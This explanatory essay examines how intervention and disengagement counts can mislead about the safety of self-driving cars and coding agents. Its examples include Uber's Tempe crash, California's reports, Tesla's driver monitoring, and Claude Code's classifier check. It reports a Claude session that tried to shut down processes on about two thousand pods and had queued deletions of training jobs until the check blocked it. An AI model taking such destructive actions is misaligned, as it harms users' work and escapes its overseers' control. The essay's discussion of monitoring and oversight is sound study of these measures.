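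The driver was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone, so the rule probably made no difference that night. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because of the phone. It listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the note-taking and that the change let it run more cars. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites a New York Times report that some employees had safety concerns about the decision.

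Removing the second person can lower the intervention count by itself. If a driver alone catches 80% of the car's errors and a passenger points out half of the rest in time, together they catch 90%. Without the passenger, caught errors fall by about 11%, which makes the car look slightly better, but missed errors double.

Each Uber car had a camera facing the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phone use, and they fired nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had examined video of the Tempe driver before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had earned a reward for her overall performance in late 2017.

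### The log on the night of the crash

The car spent about 39 minutes on public roads that evening, and an intervention log would have held two entries. The first would have been about 19 minutes before the crash, when the car warned that it was switching off autonomous mode. The driver took the wheel three seconds later, noted the event on the tablet and soon switched autonomous mode back on. The second would have been 0.02 seconds before impact, when she began to steer. At 39 mph, that put the car about a foot from the pedestrian.

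That second entry counts as an intervention although it did not prevent the death, so an analyst who assumes every takeover caught an error would wrongly credit the driver with catching this one.

A minute before the crash, the log would have looked reassuring, with one handover that the car had initiated. But the camera recording showed that while the car was moving, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the spot where she kept her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

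The gap between the two entries would not have looked suspicious either. *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. The car had taken about 23.5 minutes to return to the same stretch of road on its 11.2-mile loop, so it covered roughly nine miles in the 19 minutes without a takeover. If interventions came at random at the target rate, about half of all gaps would be longer than nine miles.

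The target figure comes from 100 pages of internal documents obtained by the New York Times and from two unnamed people familiar with the operation. These sources are good evidence that the target existed, but weaker evidence of what the number meant, because Uber kept several counts. According to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, Uber separately tracked miles per intervention of any kind, miles per takeover to avoid a "critical" situation that could cause harm, and miles per "bad experience" such as harsh braking.

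Wakabayashi compared Uber's target with Waymo's average in California of nearly 5,600 miles between takeovers, about 430 times as far. Waymo's figure covered takeovers "to steer out of trouble", which may be a narrower category than Uber's. The difference in definitions could easily explain part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Claude Code's new default

A software company can change the threshold for most of its customers at once. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check described earlier, instead of approval prompts, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three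 actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Vorwerck (2026) writes in Anthropic's post *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Vorwerck attributes this to sessions pausing less often, so "interruptions" probably means the agent pausing for the user rather than users stopping the agent.

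The setting alone could produce the whole ninefold change, even if the agent had not improved. Suppose the agent used to pause every four minutes and now pauses every 36. Over six hours of work, it pauses 10 times instead of 90. If people refuse 3% of requests in both cases, refusals fall from 2.7 to 0.3, although the agent proposes the same actions.

Anthropic also tightened oversight in some ways. The classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did in the experiment described earlier. While the classifier is on, Anthropic also suspends any standing permission from users that is broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so commands that used to skip all review now get some.

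Human oversight did become looser in another sense, because no person sees a harmful command before it runs if the classifier approves it. A user may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as that a colleague needs a particular file this afternoon.

Another weakness of the ninefold figure is that it presumably describes people who had chosen the automated check themselves, since Anthropic published it on August 7, a week before the new default took effect. These people may also have given the agent longer jobs. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and let it run until 5 a.m. That run would raise the average time between interruptions however good or bad the agent was, because the engineer intended it to work unattended.

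Gusto, a software company, found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block by the classifier. These blocks are not interventions as defined here because no person acted, but a company that added them to its human refusals could report a rising count even after its staff had stopped answering prompts.

Blocks also depend on how Anthropic tunes the classifier. Anthropic strengthened it after Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with synthetic attacks. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update like this can change the number of blocks even when the agent behaves the same way.

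Customers can also change the threshold. Administrators can set one default for a whole organisation or turn the automated check off, and users can switch modes for particular work. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he verifies each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Users who do this will have a higher intervention rate on the work where mistakes do the most harm, which could make the agent look worse at that work than it is.

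### How many machines one person watches

Uber's second crew member and Claude Code's approval prompts both kept a person closely involved with a single machine. Companies can also lower the intervention rate by giving each person more machines to supervise.

Suppose a coding agent makes five errors in a session, and a developer who watches the whole session catches four. The developer then runs four sessions at once and divides their time equally. The agents make 20 errors, five of them while the developer is watching, and the developer again catches four. Interventions per session fall from four to one, but total missed errors rise from one to 16. The developer is as busy and as alert as before. In practice they would find some of the missed errors when reviewing the finished work, but the intervention log might not include those.

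Some developers do work this way. The Nuro engineer said he usually opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. An engineer at Gusto started 2,425 sessions between December and early August, about ten a day. Both examples come from a post promoting the product, so they don't show how common these habits are.

Robotaxis without a driver on board depend on remote workers, who help when the car is stuck or its software is uncertain how to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The website Human Progress took this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without remote help.

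The staffing ratio supports a weaker version of that claim, that help takes up little of the driving time, but it doesn't show how often the cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, which would take about 200,000 hours at an average of 20 mph. If each remote worker helped one car at a time, without a break, they could assist for only about 6% of the driving time. But if each request took a minute, they could answer about 700,000 a week, which is more than one for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides.

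In an investigation begun in February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers step in. All seven refused to answer, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

A published count would still be hard to compare between companies, because an intervention may be advice at one company and remote driving at another. Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote driving. Some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but had not done so with robotaxis in service on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph.

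A remote intervention can also create an error. The Markey report cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The four outcomes described earlier don't cover this case, because the only interventions they include are those that catch an error or interrupt a sound action.

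Regulators sometimes set the ratio of remote operators to cars. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three cars, out of concern for traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. Under the old rule, a Chinese company would have needed about 14 times as many operators per car as Waymo, even if its cars drove equally well. An operator with three cars could watch the road and step in unasked, which would be hard for a Waymo operator responsible for 43, so the stricter rule could also have led to more interventions per mile.

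### Rules that make drivers watch

In a privately owned car with partial automation, the supervisor is a customer. The manufacturer can't train or discipline its customers, so it relies on the car to monitor them. Sensors or a camera check for signs of attention, and the car warns the driver when there are none.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people for a month as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's supervision. At the time, the car judged attention only by whether the driver turned the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't, the car flashed a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

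The drivers received 3,858 reminders over 1,233 trips and learned the system's timing. In the second half of the month they responded faster, so fewer warnings escalated. But they also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities, which set off more first-stage reminders.

A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that its customers were becoming more attentive, when they had become better at avoiding the warnings. The sample was small, twelve of the drivers were men, and newer systems also use cameras. Even so, the study shows that people adapt to whatever signal the car measures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran it with MIT, reached the same conclusion. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a companion study in which some drivers multitasked more as they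 grew comfortable with the technology, while others were distracted from the start.

Stricter monitoring can increase takeovers in two ways. More attentive drivers notice more of the car's errors, and drivers who ignore the warnings lose the automation and have to drive by hand. Suppose a car makes ten errors in 1,000 miles and a loosely monitored driver catches five. Under stricter monitoring, the driver catches eight and is locked out of the automation four times. Takeovers rise from five to 12 although the car drives as before. If the manufacturer relaxed the rules again, takeovers would fall by 58%, and the owner might wrongly attribute the drop to a software update.

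The four lockouts reflect the driver's behaviour rather than the car's. Mueller and colleagues' study had 16 lockouts, and drivers had fewer over time. A company that counted every return to manual control as an intervention would have recorded some improvement unrelated to how well Autopilot drove.

Drivers may also respond to strict monitoring by using the automation less, or only on easy roads. Takeovers per mile could then fall even though the drivers are watching more closely.

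Regulators are still arguing about how strict the monitoring should be. Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in 2023 to make sure drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), a US congressman asked the federal road safety agency in September 2026 whether it had evaluated how well Tesla's safeguards work when drivers block the camera or wear sunglasses. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos show that people can defeat or evade the monitoring, but they don't establish how many do.

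When Tesla applied for European approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, it asked for five exemptions from existing rules. According to *Article 39*, Tesla's summary of its evidence, two of them would let the car stop asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, on highways and on other roads, whenever it can monitor them visually. Europe has approved the system based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

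As evidence that drivers stay attentive, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after the car warned the driver. A less sensitive monitor would produce a lower figure from the same drivers. Tesla also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than in its manually driven cars with active safety features. That measure doesn't depend on warnings, but Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't adjust for weather, traffic density or time of day.

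### The case for stepping in less

Companies have good reasons to discourage people from stepping in too early. A needless takeover interrupts the work and can be dangerous, for example if a driver brakes hard in traffic. It also stops engineers from seeing what the agent would have done.

For example, a test driver might have 20 worrying moments, four of which would end in a collision if nobody acted, about the proportion in the Waymo simulations mentioned earlier. A driver told to take over whenever uneasy does so 20 times, so the company never sees on the road that the car would have handled 16 of them. A driver told to wait lets 12 of the harmless moments play out and takes over in the other eight, including all four dangerous ones. Takeovers fall by 60% and engineers get 12 complete examples of the car's behaviour, but a single late reaction in a dangerous moment could cause a collision.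 Engineers could instead learn about many of the harmless moments by replaying them in a simulator after an early takeover.

Waiting to step in does much less harm when someone can undo the mistake. A coding agent that takes a wrong approach in a separate copy of the code wastes some time, but the tests may reveal the error more clearly than stopping the agent halfway would. Nuro's overnight agents work on problems with a measurable score, so a person can check the result in the morning. Anthropic reports that customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who use the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests. Fewer pauses plausibly account for some of the increase, though heavier users may have adopted the check sooner, and the figure does not measure code quality.

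The same agents can also do damage that is hard to reverse. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The automated check stopped it, and this second safeguard made a permissive rule for the human supervisor tolerable in that case.

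In Tempe the second safeguard was missing. Uber told its drivers not to intervene in emergencies unless a collision was imminent, while its software delayed braking to give the driver time to act. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again, limited the speed to 25 mph and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a manager if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also let the car brake as soon as it detected an emergency. Uber had delayed braking because it feared false alarms, but it reported that the change had not caused more of them at the lower speed.

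## What happens when companies report their own intervention counts?

Uber kept several intervention counts for its own use, and the public saw them only after the New York Times obtained internal documents. California had required annual public reports of disengagements since 2014, and in early 2018 it was the only state that did (Bigelow, 2018, *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*). But each company decided which takeovers to report, and its reputation depended partly on the total.

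### The legal definition

The California Code of Regulations counted a disengagement when autonomous mode was turned off because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required the driver to take over immediately. For cars without a driver, it counted one when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required turning off autonomous mode. Each January, companies had to describe the past year's disengagements, including the type of road and the cause in plain language, and give the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode.

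The DMV gave companies conflicting guidance on which takeovers met this standard. Waymo (2016) quoted the DMV's explanation that the definition would keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". Ten years later, California DMV wrote that the same rule had required companies to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that followed the first explanation would have left out disengagements it had to report under the second.

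### What companies left out

Waymo interpreted the rule narrowly. Its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. Waymo replayed its drivers' takeovers in a simulator to help judge which ones mattered for safety, and reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles.

A small change in which disengagements Waymo judged reportable could have changed its published rate substantially. If its cars disengaged 5,000 times that year, for example, classifying another 1% of these as reportable would have raised the reported total from 124 to 174, a 40% increase with the same cars and drivers.

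The filing also shows that some types of disengagement fell much more than others. Waymo's overall rate fell by 75% from the previous period, from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 miles. Disengagements that the software triggered when it detected a failure fell by 89%, but safety-related takeovers by drivers fell by only 19%. There were roughly 70 of these takeovers in the first period and 80 in the second, over more miles, so the 19% drop could be due to chance. About 95% of the overall drop came from disengagements triggered by software, which could have fallen because the car improved or because its fault detection became less sensitive.

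Apple changed what it counted as a disengagement partway through its first report. According to AppleInsider, Apple told the state that its cars had driven 24,604 miles by June 2018, with 40,198 takeovers by drivers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, or more than three disengagements per mile in total. From July, Apple counted only "Important Disengagements", which might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation, and reported 28 in 56,135 miles.

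The distance per reported disengagement therefore rose more than 6,000-fold, from about a third of a mile to 2,005 miles. Apple's cars may also have improved or driven on easier roads, but the new definition surely accounts for most of the increase. Apple at least told the state about the new definition and gave the figures for both periods.

Later news reports compared Apple's numbers without accounting for this change. Claims Journal reported that Apple had gone from one mile per disengagement in 2018 to about 118 in 2019. But MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) shows that the 2018 figure combined the two definitions. Apple had told the state that it expected to keep reporting Important Disengagements. If it did, the comparable figure for 2018 was 2,005 miles, and Apple's miles per disengagement fell about 17-fold instead of rising about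 100-fold.

Fortune (2021) took Apple's increase from 118 miles per disengagement in 2019 to 145 in 2020 as a sign that its technology had improved. Apple reported 64 disengagements in 2019 and 130 in 2020, when it drove more than twice as many miles. These counts are small enough that chance could explain the difference in rates.

Cruise did not report one takeover that an onlooker had described on Twitter. According to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*, a Cruise car was in a San Francisco crosswalk in November 2017 when the light turned red, and the driver took over and drove through the intersection. Cruise told Jalopnik that the driver did this to avoid blocking the crosswalk, and that the company didn't need to report the takeover because there had been no system failure and no immediate safety need. Cruise's interpretation of the definition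 is defensible, but a person still had to complete the manoeuvre.

Cruise may have left many disengagements out of its count. It reported six "qualifying disengagements" in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco in November 2016, or about one every 380 miles. Someone involved in the testing said that one car typically had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours, over several dozen miles. If that means about one every ten miles, Cruise reported roughly one in 38. But this is one unnamed person's recollection, and that person may have defined "safety-related" more broadly than the law does.

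Other companies disagreed even about the start and end of a drive. Nvidia counted those disengagements and Nissan did not.

Crash reports give outsiders a partial check on disengagement counts, because companies had to file them separately. Bigelow noted that Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements in both September and October 2017. Another driver can hit a test car without anyone taking the wheel, so this doesn't prove that Cruise under-reported. But Cruise's crash rate for the year was about 14 times Waymo's, while its disengagement rate was similar: one per 5,224 miles between September and November, compared with Waymo's one per 5,596 for the year. Cruise attributed its crashes partly to San Francisco's difficult traffic. That traffic should also have led to more takeovers, so the similar disengagement rates are surprising.

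### What the state learned by asking again

In 2018 the DMV asked eight companies to clarify their reports for the previous year. The reports were required to use plain language, but they included phrases such as "perception discrepancy", which Waymo explained meant that a component such as a camera or radar had failed to detect an object correctly (Walford, 2018, *California DMV’s Request For Clarifications Show The Problems With Self-Driving Testing*). In Waymo's 2016 filing, "software discrepancy" was the largest category, with 51 of the 124 disengagements.

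The new answers were much more informative. Transport Topics' *Autonomous Cars’ Shortcomings Revealed in California DMV Reports* describes a Baidu car that was slow to perceive a pedestrian walking into the street, and a Telenav system that mistook an overpass for a stopped car. Cruise's cars had planned turns into oncoming traffic and into gaps that were too small. Yet Cruise had reported that none of its disengagements resulted from a failure of the technology. Both accounts can be true only if "failure" means something like a broken component and excludes bad decisions by working software.

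Consumer Watchdog, a Californian non-profit, accused the companies of trying to "hide behind technical jargon". Its complaint was reasonable, but the clarifications covered only disengagements that the companies had chosen to report, so they could not reveal missing ones such as Pickle's.

### Koopman's argument about incentives

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, argued in 2020 on the blog Safe Autonomy that the reports could make road testing more dangerous. Journalists rank companies by disengagement rate, and investors may use the ranking to decide whom to fund. A company can therefore look better by telling its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, even though taking over early makes testing safer.

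Koopman illustrated this with a test car that runs a red light on an empty street late at night. The driver, who has been told to keep the numbers looking good, sees no traffic and doesn't intervene, so there is no disengagement to report.

The pressure is strong because changing drivers' instructions can improve the figures faster than improving the car. If 80% of takeovers are precautionary, as the analysis of test reports described earlier suggests, halving the car's dangerous errors reduces a company's count by only 10%. Persuading drivers to skip half of their precautionary takeovers reduces it by 40%, though some of those takeovers would have prevented a crash.

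Companies have a similar incentive to choose easy roads and conditions. Koopman expected a company's intervention count to rise when it started testing in the rain, while a company that wanted an impressive figure could drive around an empty block at 4 a.m. in good weather.

Koopman did not accuse any company of deliberately gaming the numbers, and there is little direct evidence that any did. Uber set its target for miles per intervention in Arizona, which did not require public reports, so a company can set such a target even without a public ranking.

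Still, people in the industry described similar pressures. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt wrote that companies chose easy demonstration routes and avoided areas with cyclists and pedestrians to limit disengagements. Companies could also avoid reporting by testing in Arizona and Florida, which Claims Journal said had become testing hubs partly because they had no disclosure requirements.

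### A bad measure or the only one?

The companies mainly complained that the metric was a poor indicator of whether a car was ready for service. When California released the 2019 figures, Waymo wrote that they did "not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities. Vogt called the idea that they showed readiness for commercial use "a myth".

Waymo's complaint is hard to reconcile with its statement a year earlier that a lower rate showed its cars were "getting better", though it had added that judging progress required looking at more than disengagements. Waymo and Cruise had both improved in 2019, to 13,219 and 12,221 miles per disengagement respectively, and were among the leaders, so they were not making excuses for poor results.

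Consumer groups replied that the public had nothing better. "We have no idea what's happening in the other states," John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog told Bigelow. Claims Journal called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. Jim McPherson, an autonomous-vehicle lawyer, told the publication that some of the companies' objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies could have explained their disengagements better.

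Critics of the industry also misused the figures. Bigelow reported that 12 companies had recorded 2,304 disengagements over 507,126 miles, an average of one every 220 miles, which Simpson took as evidence that the cars were not ready. But Bosch and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 1,440 of those disengagements in only 2,542 miles. Without those two companies, the average was one every 584 miles. Bosch said it was using its cars to test difficult situations for systems it did not plan to sell soon.

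The companies were right about the ranking and the consumer groups about disclosure. The 2018 clarifications suggest that descriptions of each event were more useful than the total because readers could learn from them how a car had failed. The reports could have left out the total and kept the descriptions.

The state had long warned people not to rank companies by the total. When California DMV announced the 2018 figures, it said they were "not intended to compare one company with another". It gave a similar warning in February 2026, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Those reports, the last under the old rule, covered more than 9 million test miles. They left out driving under deployment permits, which allow commercial service, so the state was no longer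 getting disengagement counts from the cars closest to ordinary use.

### What replaced the disengagement report

On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must start reporting under the new measures 120 days after the rules take effect, and must file most of the reports monthly.

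California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says stakeholders asked the department to require reports of system failures instead of disengagements, partly to avoid burdensome reporting of routine events. The department's final explanation was that the new data should reflect performance issues "rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

This answers part of Koopman's objection, since a company no longer has to report a takeover just because its driver was cautious. But people's choices still affect the new measures.

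| Measure | What a company must report | How people can still affect it |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | The driver must notice and take over, and the company decides whether there was a malfunction |
| Immobilised vehicle | A driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs someone to drive or retrieve it | Remote staff can affect whether the car gets moving without a human driver |
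| Hard braking | The automated system brakes sharply on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | A test driver can take over before the system brakes |

The system-failure measure depends most on the test driver. If a driver looking at a phone misses a malfunction, it goes unreported unless there is a crash. The measure can therefore improve when drivers pay less attention, just as the disengagement count could.

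The California DMV's new rule closes one loophole by requiring companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations". Koopman had imagined a company that reported a takeover only if a simulation showed that the car would have hit something. Such a company would not count a takeover if the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch.

However, the word "malfunction" may leave a bigger gap. If a car misjudges a cyclist while every component works as designed, a company could argue that there was no malfunction and leave the takeover out of its report. The DMV might disagree, because the definition also covers situations where the system's performance is degraded. In Waymo's 2016 filing, 30 of the 124 disengagements were for unwanted manoeuvres. The number of those that would count under the new rule depends on how the company and the state interpret it.

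The measure of immobilised vehicles covers only driverless cars, so no test driver is involved, but remote workers still are. The rules are unclear about whether a car counts if a remote worker helps it start moving again. The definition requires that someone drive or retrieve the car, which seems to exclude a car that resumes after a remote worker gives it advice. But the reporting form lists a command from a remote assistant as one way to move the car.

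The hard-braking measure counts an event when the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Because the threshold is fixed, the company doesn't have to judge whether the braking was necessary, but a test driver can still influence the count. A driver who takes over early prevents the automated system from braking hard, so a company with cautious drivers will tend to report fewer events. The measure therefore rewards early takeovers, which intervention counts discouraged.

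A count of hard braking could also encourage companies to make their cars brake less readily. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking shows how dangerous that can be. Crash reports provide some protection against this, since a car that fails to brake for an obstacle may hit it. But none of these measures shows how many of a car's errors the test driver would have caught.

The new system-failure reports must describe each event in plain language, as the old reports had to, and must also give its time and location. These details may be the reports' most useful feature. The totals will probably be lower than the old disengagement counts because the new definition is meant to exclude precautionary takeovers. Reading that difference as progress would repeat the mistake that news reports made with Apple.

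### The person who has to step in

A company's incentives affect how its test drivers supervise the car, and drivers may have other reasons not to intervene. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring companies by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive" because drivers feel pressure when deciding whether to intervene.

Blame can have this effect even when nobody publishes a count. A manager can question every takeover, but a risky moment that the driver let pass may go unnoticed. A driver who worries about criticism therefore has a reason to wait, at least until a crash seems likely.

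Paperwork can also discourage takeovers. In the earlier example, a test driver should take over whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 1,000. If a long form after each takeover makes taking over four times as burdensome for the driver, that threshold rises to 1 in 250, or 0.4%. The driver would then let the car continue when the chance of a collision is 0.2% or 0.3%. The company could avoid this by recording the event automatically, as Waymo did, and asking the driver for a short comment later.

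A bonus for few interventions would work the same way. It would resemble the prizes some employers give to workers or teams that report no injuries. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office estimated in *Workplace Safety and Health* that a quarter of American manufacturers had safety incentive programmes. Experts the office consulted warned that rewarding low injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries, though the office found little research on the question.

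There is better evidence that injury counts depend on the employer. *Organizational injury rate underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury records of 38 construction contractors with a separate record of injuries. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have reported, while those with a good safety climate left out 47%. The study did not test bonuses, but it shows that a low count can come from an employer that takes safety less seriously.

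Suppressing takeovers could be worse than suppressing injury reports. A worker who hides a sprained wrist has already been hurt, but if a car logs every takeover automatically, a test driver can lower the count only by letting the car keep driving when they would otherwise have taken over. Automatic logging makes the records more accurate but doesn't remove the pressure on the driver, so the company also has to make sure that nobody loses money or standing by taking over.

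Developers who supervise coding agents face milder versions of these pressures. Approving a command may take one keystroke, while refusing it can mean explaining what the agent should do instead. An employer that rewards staff for finishing more work gives them another reason to approve.

### When AI developers count for themselves

AI developers publish intervention figures voluntarily, so they can choose what to measure and when to publish. Anthropic has reported refusals per prompt, interruptions per turn, interventions per session and the time between interruptions. Each can be a sensible measure, but outsiders can't convert one into another or calculate the same figure for a competitor. Kiro and Claude Code have similar approval rates, but even these may not be comparable, because each company decides which actions trigger an approval prompt.

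A developer's commercial interest doesn't always favour a low count. Anthropic presented its staff's falling interventions alongside evidence that its agent had improved, but it treated users' low refusal rate as evidence of inattention. Both interpretations may be right, because the figures come from different people and measure different things. Still, a company can use a low count to promote either a better agent or a replacement for human approval.

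Sometimes the developer's own model also does the classifying, as when Claude judged whether the staff's sessions had succeeded. Suppose 20% of sessions fail throughout a study, and the grading model detects 80% of the failures at first but only 60% after the agent's mistakes become subtler. The reported failure rate would drop from 16% to 12%, although the agent fails as often as before.

It makes sense to use a model for this work because people could not read hundreds of thousands of sessions, and many users would not want them to. Software can count simple events such as interruptions without a model's judgement. For the rest, a company could have people outside the team check a random sample of the model's classifications, from sessions whose users had agreed, and publish how often the checkers disagreed with the model.

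Voluntary reporting also has advantages over California's scheme. Anthropic published the reasons people gave for interrupting and the finding that experienced users interrupted more often, which a company seeking only a low number might have left out. If regulators instead required every developer to publish one intervention rate, they could recreate the contest that Koopman described. Coding-agent companies could lower their rate more easily than car companies, because they can reduce prompts for most of their users by changing a default.

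Even without a common score, developers can make their figures more useful by explaining how they calculate them. Anthropic did not do this for its two refusal rates. Apple's letter to California was better because it gave the date of the new definition and the counts before and after it. If Apple had also counted one month's disengagements under both definitions, it would have shown how much of the 6,000-fold change came from the new definition.

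## How can one tell whether a fall comes from the agent or the supervisor?

Even a company that can explain exactly how it counts interventions needs to know how many errors nobody stopped before it can tell why the count fell. The table shows what each combination of the two counts suggests, assuming the amount and difficulty of the work stay the same.

| | Escaped errors falling | Escaped errors steady | Escaped errors rising |
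|---|---|---|---|
| **Interventions falling** | The agent makes fewer errors | The agent makes fewer errors, but supervisors catch a smaller share | Supervisors catch a smaller share, and the agent may be better or worse |
| **Interventions steady** | The agent makes fewer errors and supervisors catch a larger share | Probably nothing has changed | The agent makes more errors and supervisors catch a smaller share |
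| **Interventions rising** | Supervisors catch a larger share, and the agent may be better or worse | The agent makes more errors, but supervisors catch a larger share | The agent makes more errors |

If needless interventions are rare, interventions plus escaped errors add up to the agent's total errors. When both numbers fall, the agent must have made fewer errors. When interventions fall and escaped errors rise, supervisors must have caught a smaller share of the errors, whether the agent made more errors or fewer.

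A result in the top left cell doesn't rule out a decline in supervision. In an earlier example, both numbers fell although the catch rate had dropped from 80% to 50%. The table can also mislead if the only change is that supervisors stop interrupting sound actions. Interventions then fall and escaped errors stay the same, so a reader of the table would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved and the supervisors had slackened.

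It is hard to tell whether a fall comes from the agent or the supervisor, because people who check less also find fewer of the mistakes that got past them. A company hears about some escaped errors through crashes, complaints and bug reports, but looser supervision can still lower both the intervention rate and the count of escaped errors, making the agent look better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation, so in many companies the same people's attention may affect both counts.

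### Planting errors

A company can measure its supervisors' catch rate by planting errors at random moments in ordinary work, making sure they can do no damage, and calculating the share that supervisors stop. Dividing the number of real errors caught by that share gives an estimate of the total number of real errors. If supervisors stopped 40 real errors in a quarter and half of the planted ones, the agent made about 80 real errors, and about 40 escaped.

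Suppose supervisors stop only 20 real errors in the next quarter. If they still catch half of the planted errors, the agent made about 40 real errors and has improved. If they now catch only 25% of the planted errors, the agent still made about 80 real errors, and about 60 escaped.

Airports test baggage screeners by adding stored images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a planted image. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw between July 2015 and June 2019. The system added planted images to 2.9% of bags.

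The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images were a useful guide to skill. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, probably because some planted images look artificial.

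Planted errors that are easier to catch than real ones distort the estimate of escaped errors much more than the estimate of total errors. If supervisors stop 40 real errors and 90% of planted ones, a company will conclude that the agent made about 44 errors and that 4 escaped. If supervisors actually catch 79% of real errors, the agent made about 51 and 11 escaped.

The airport's screeners also caught a growing share of planted images over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The system used two libraries of about 1,000 images, each showing about 250 items from different angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Regular screeners would have seen the same items repeatedly.

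If familiarity explains the trend, the correction will make the agent look better than it is. Suppose supervisors still catch half of real errors but now recognise 80% of the planted ones. If they catch 40 real errors, the company will estimate that the agent made 50 errors instead of 80, and conclude that it has improved.

A company also needs to plant many errors. If supervisors catch 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%, so 40 catches of real errors could mean the agent made between about 56 and about 140. If they catch 100 out of 200, that range narrows to between 70 and 93.

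Judging individual supervisors takes even more data. Buser and colleagues found that a rough ranking of screeners required about 100 planted images each. A ranking reliable enough to affect someone's job required at least 159 per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when screeners' scores had become more alike. In that last half-year, more than 80% of screeners had seen fewer than the required number.

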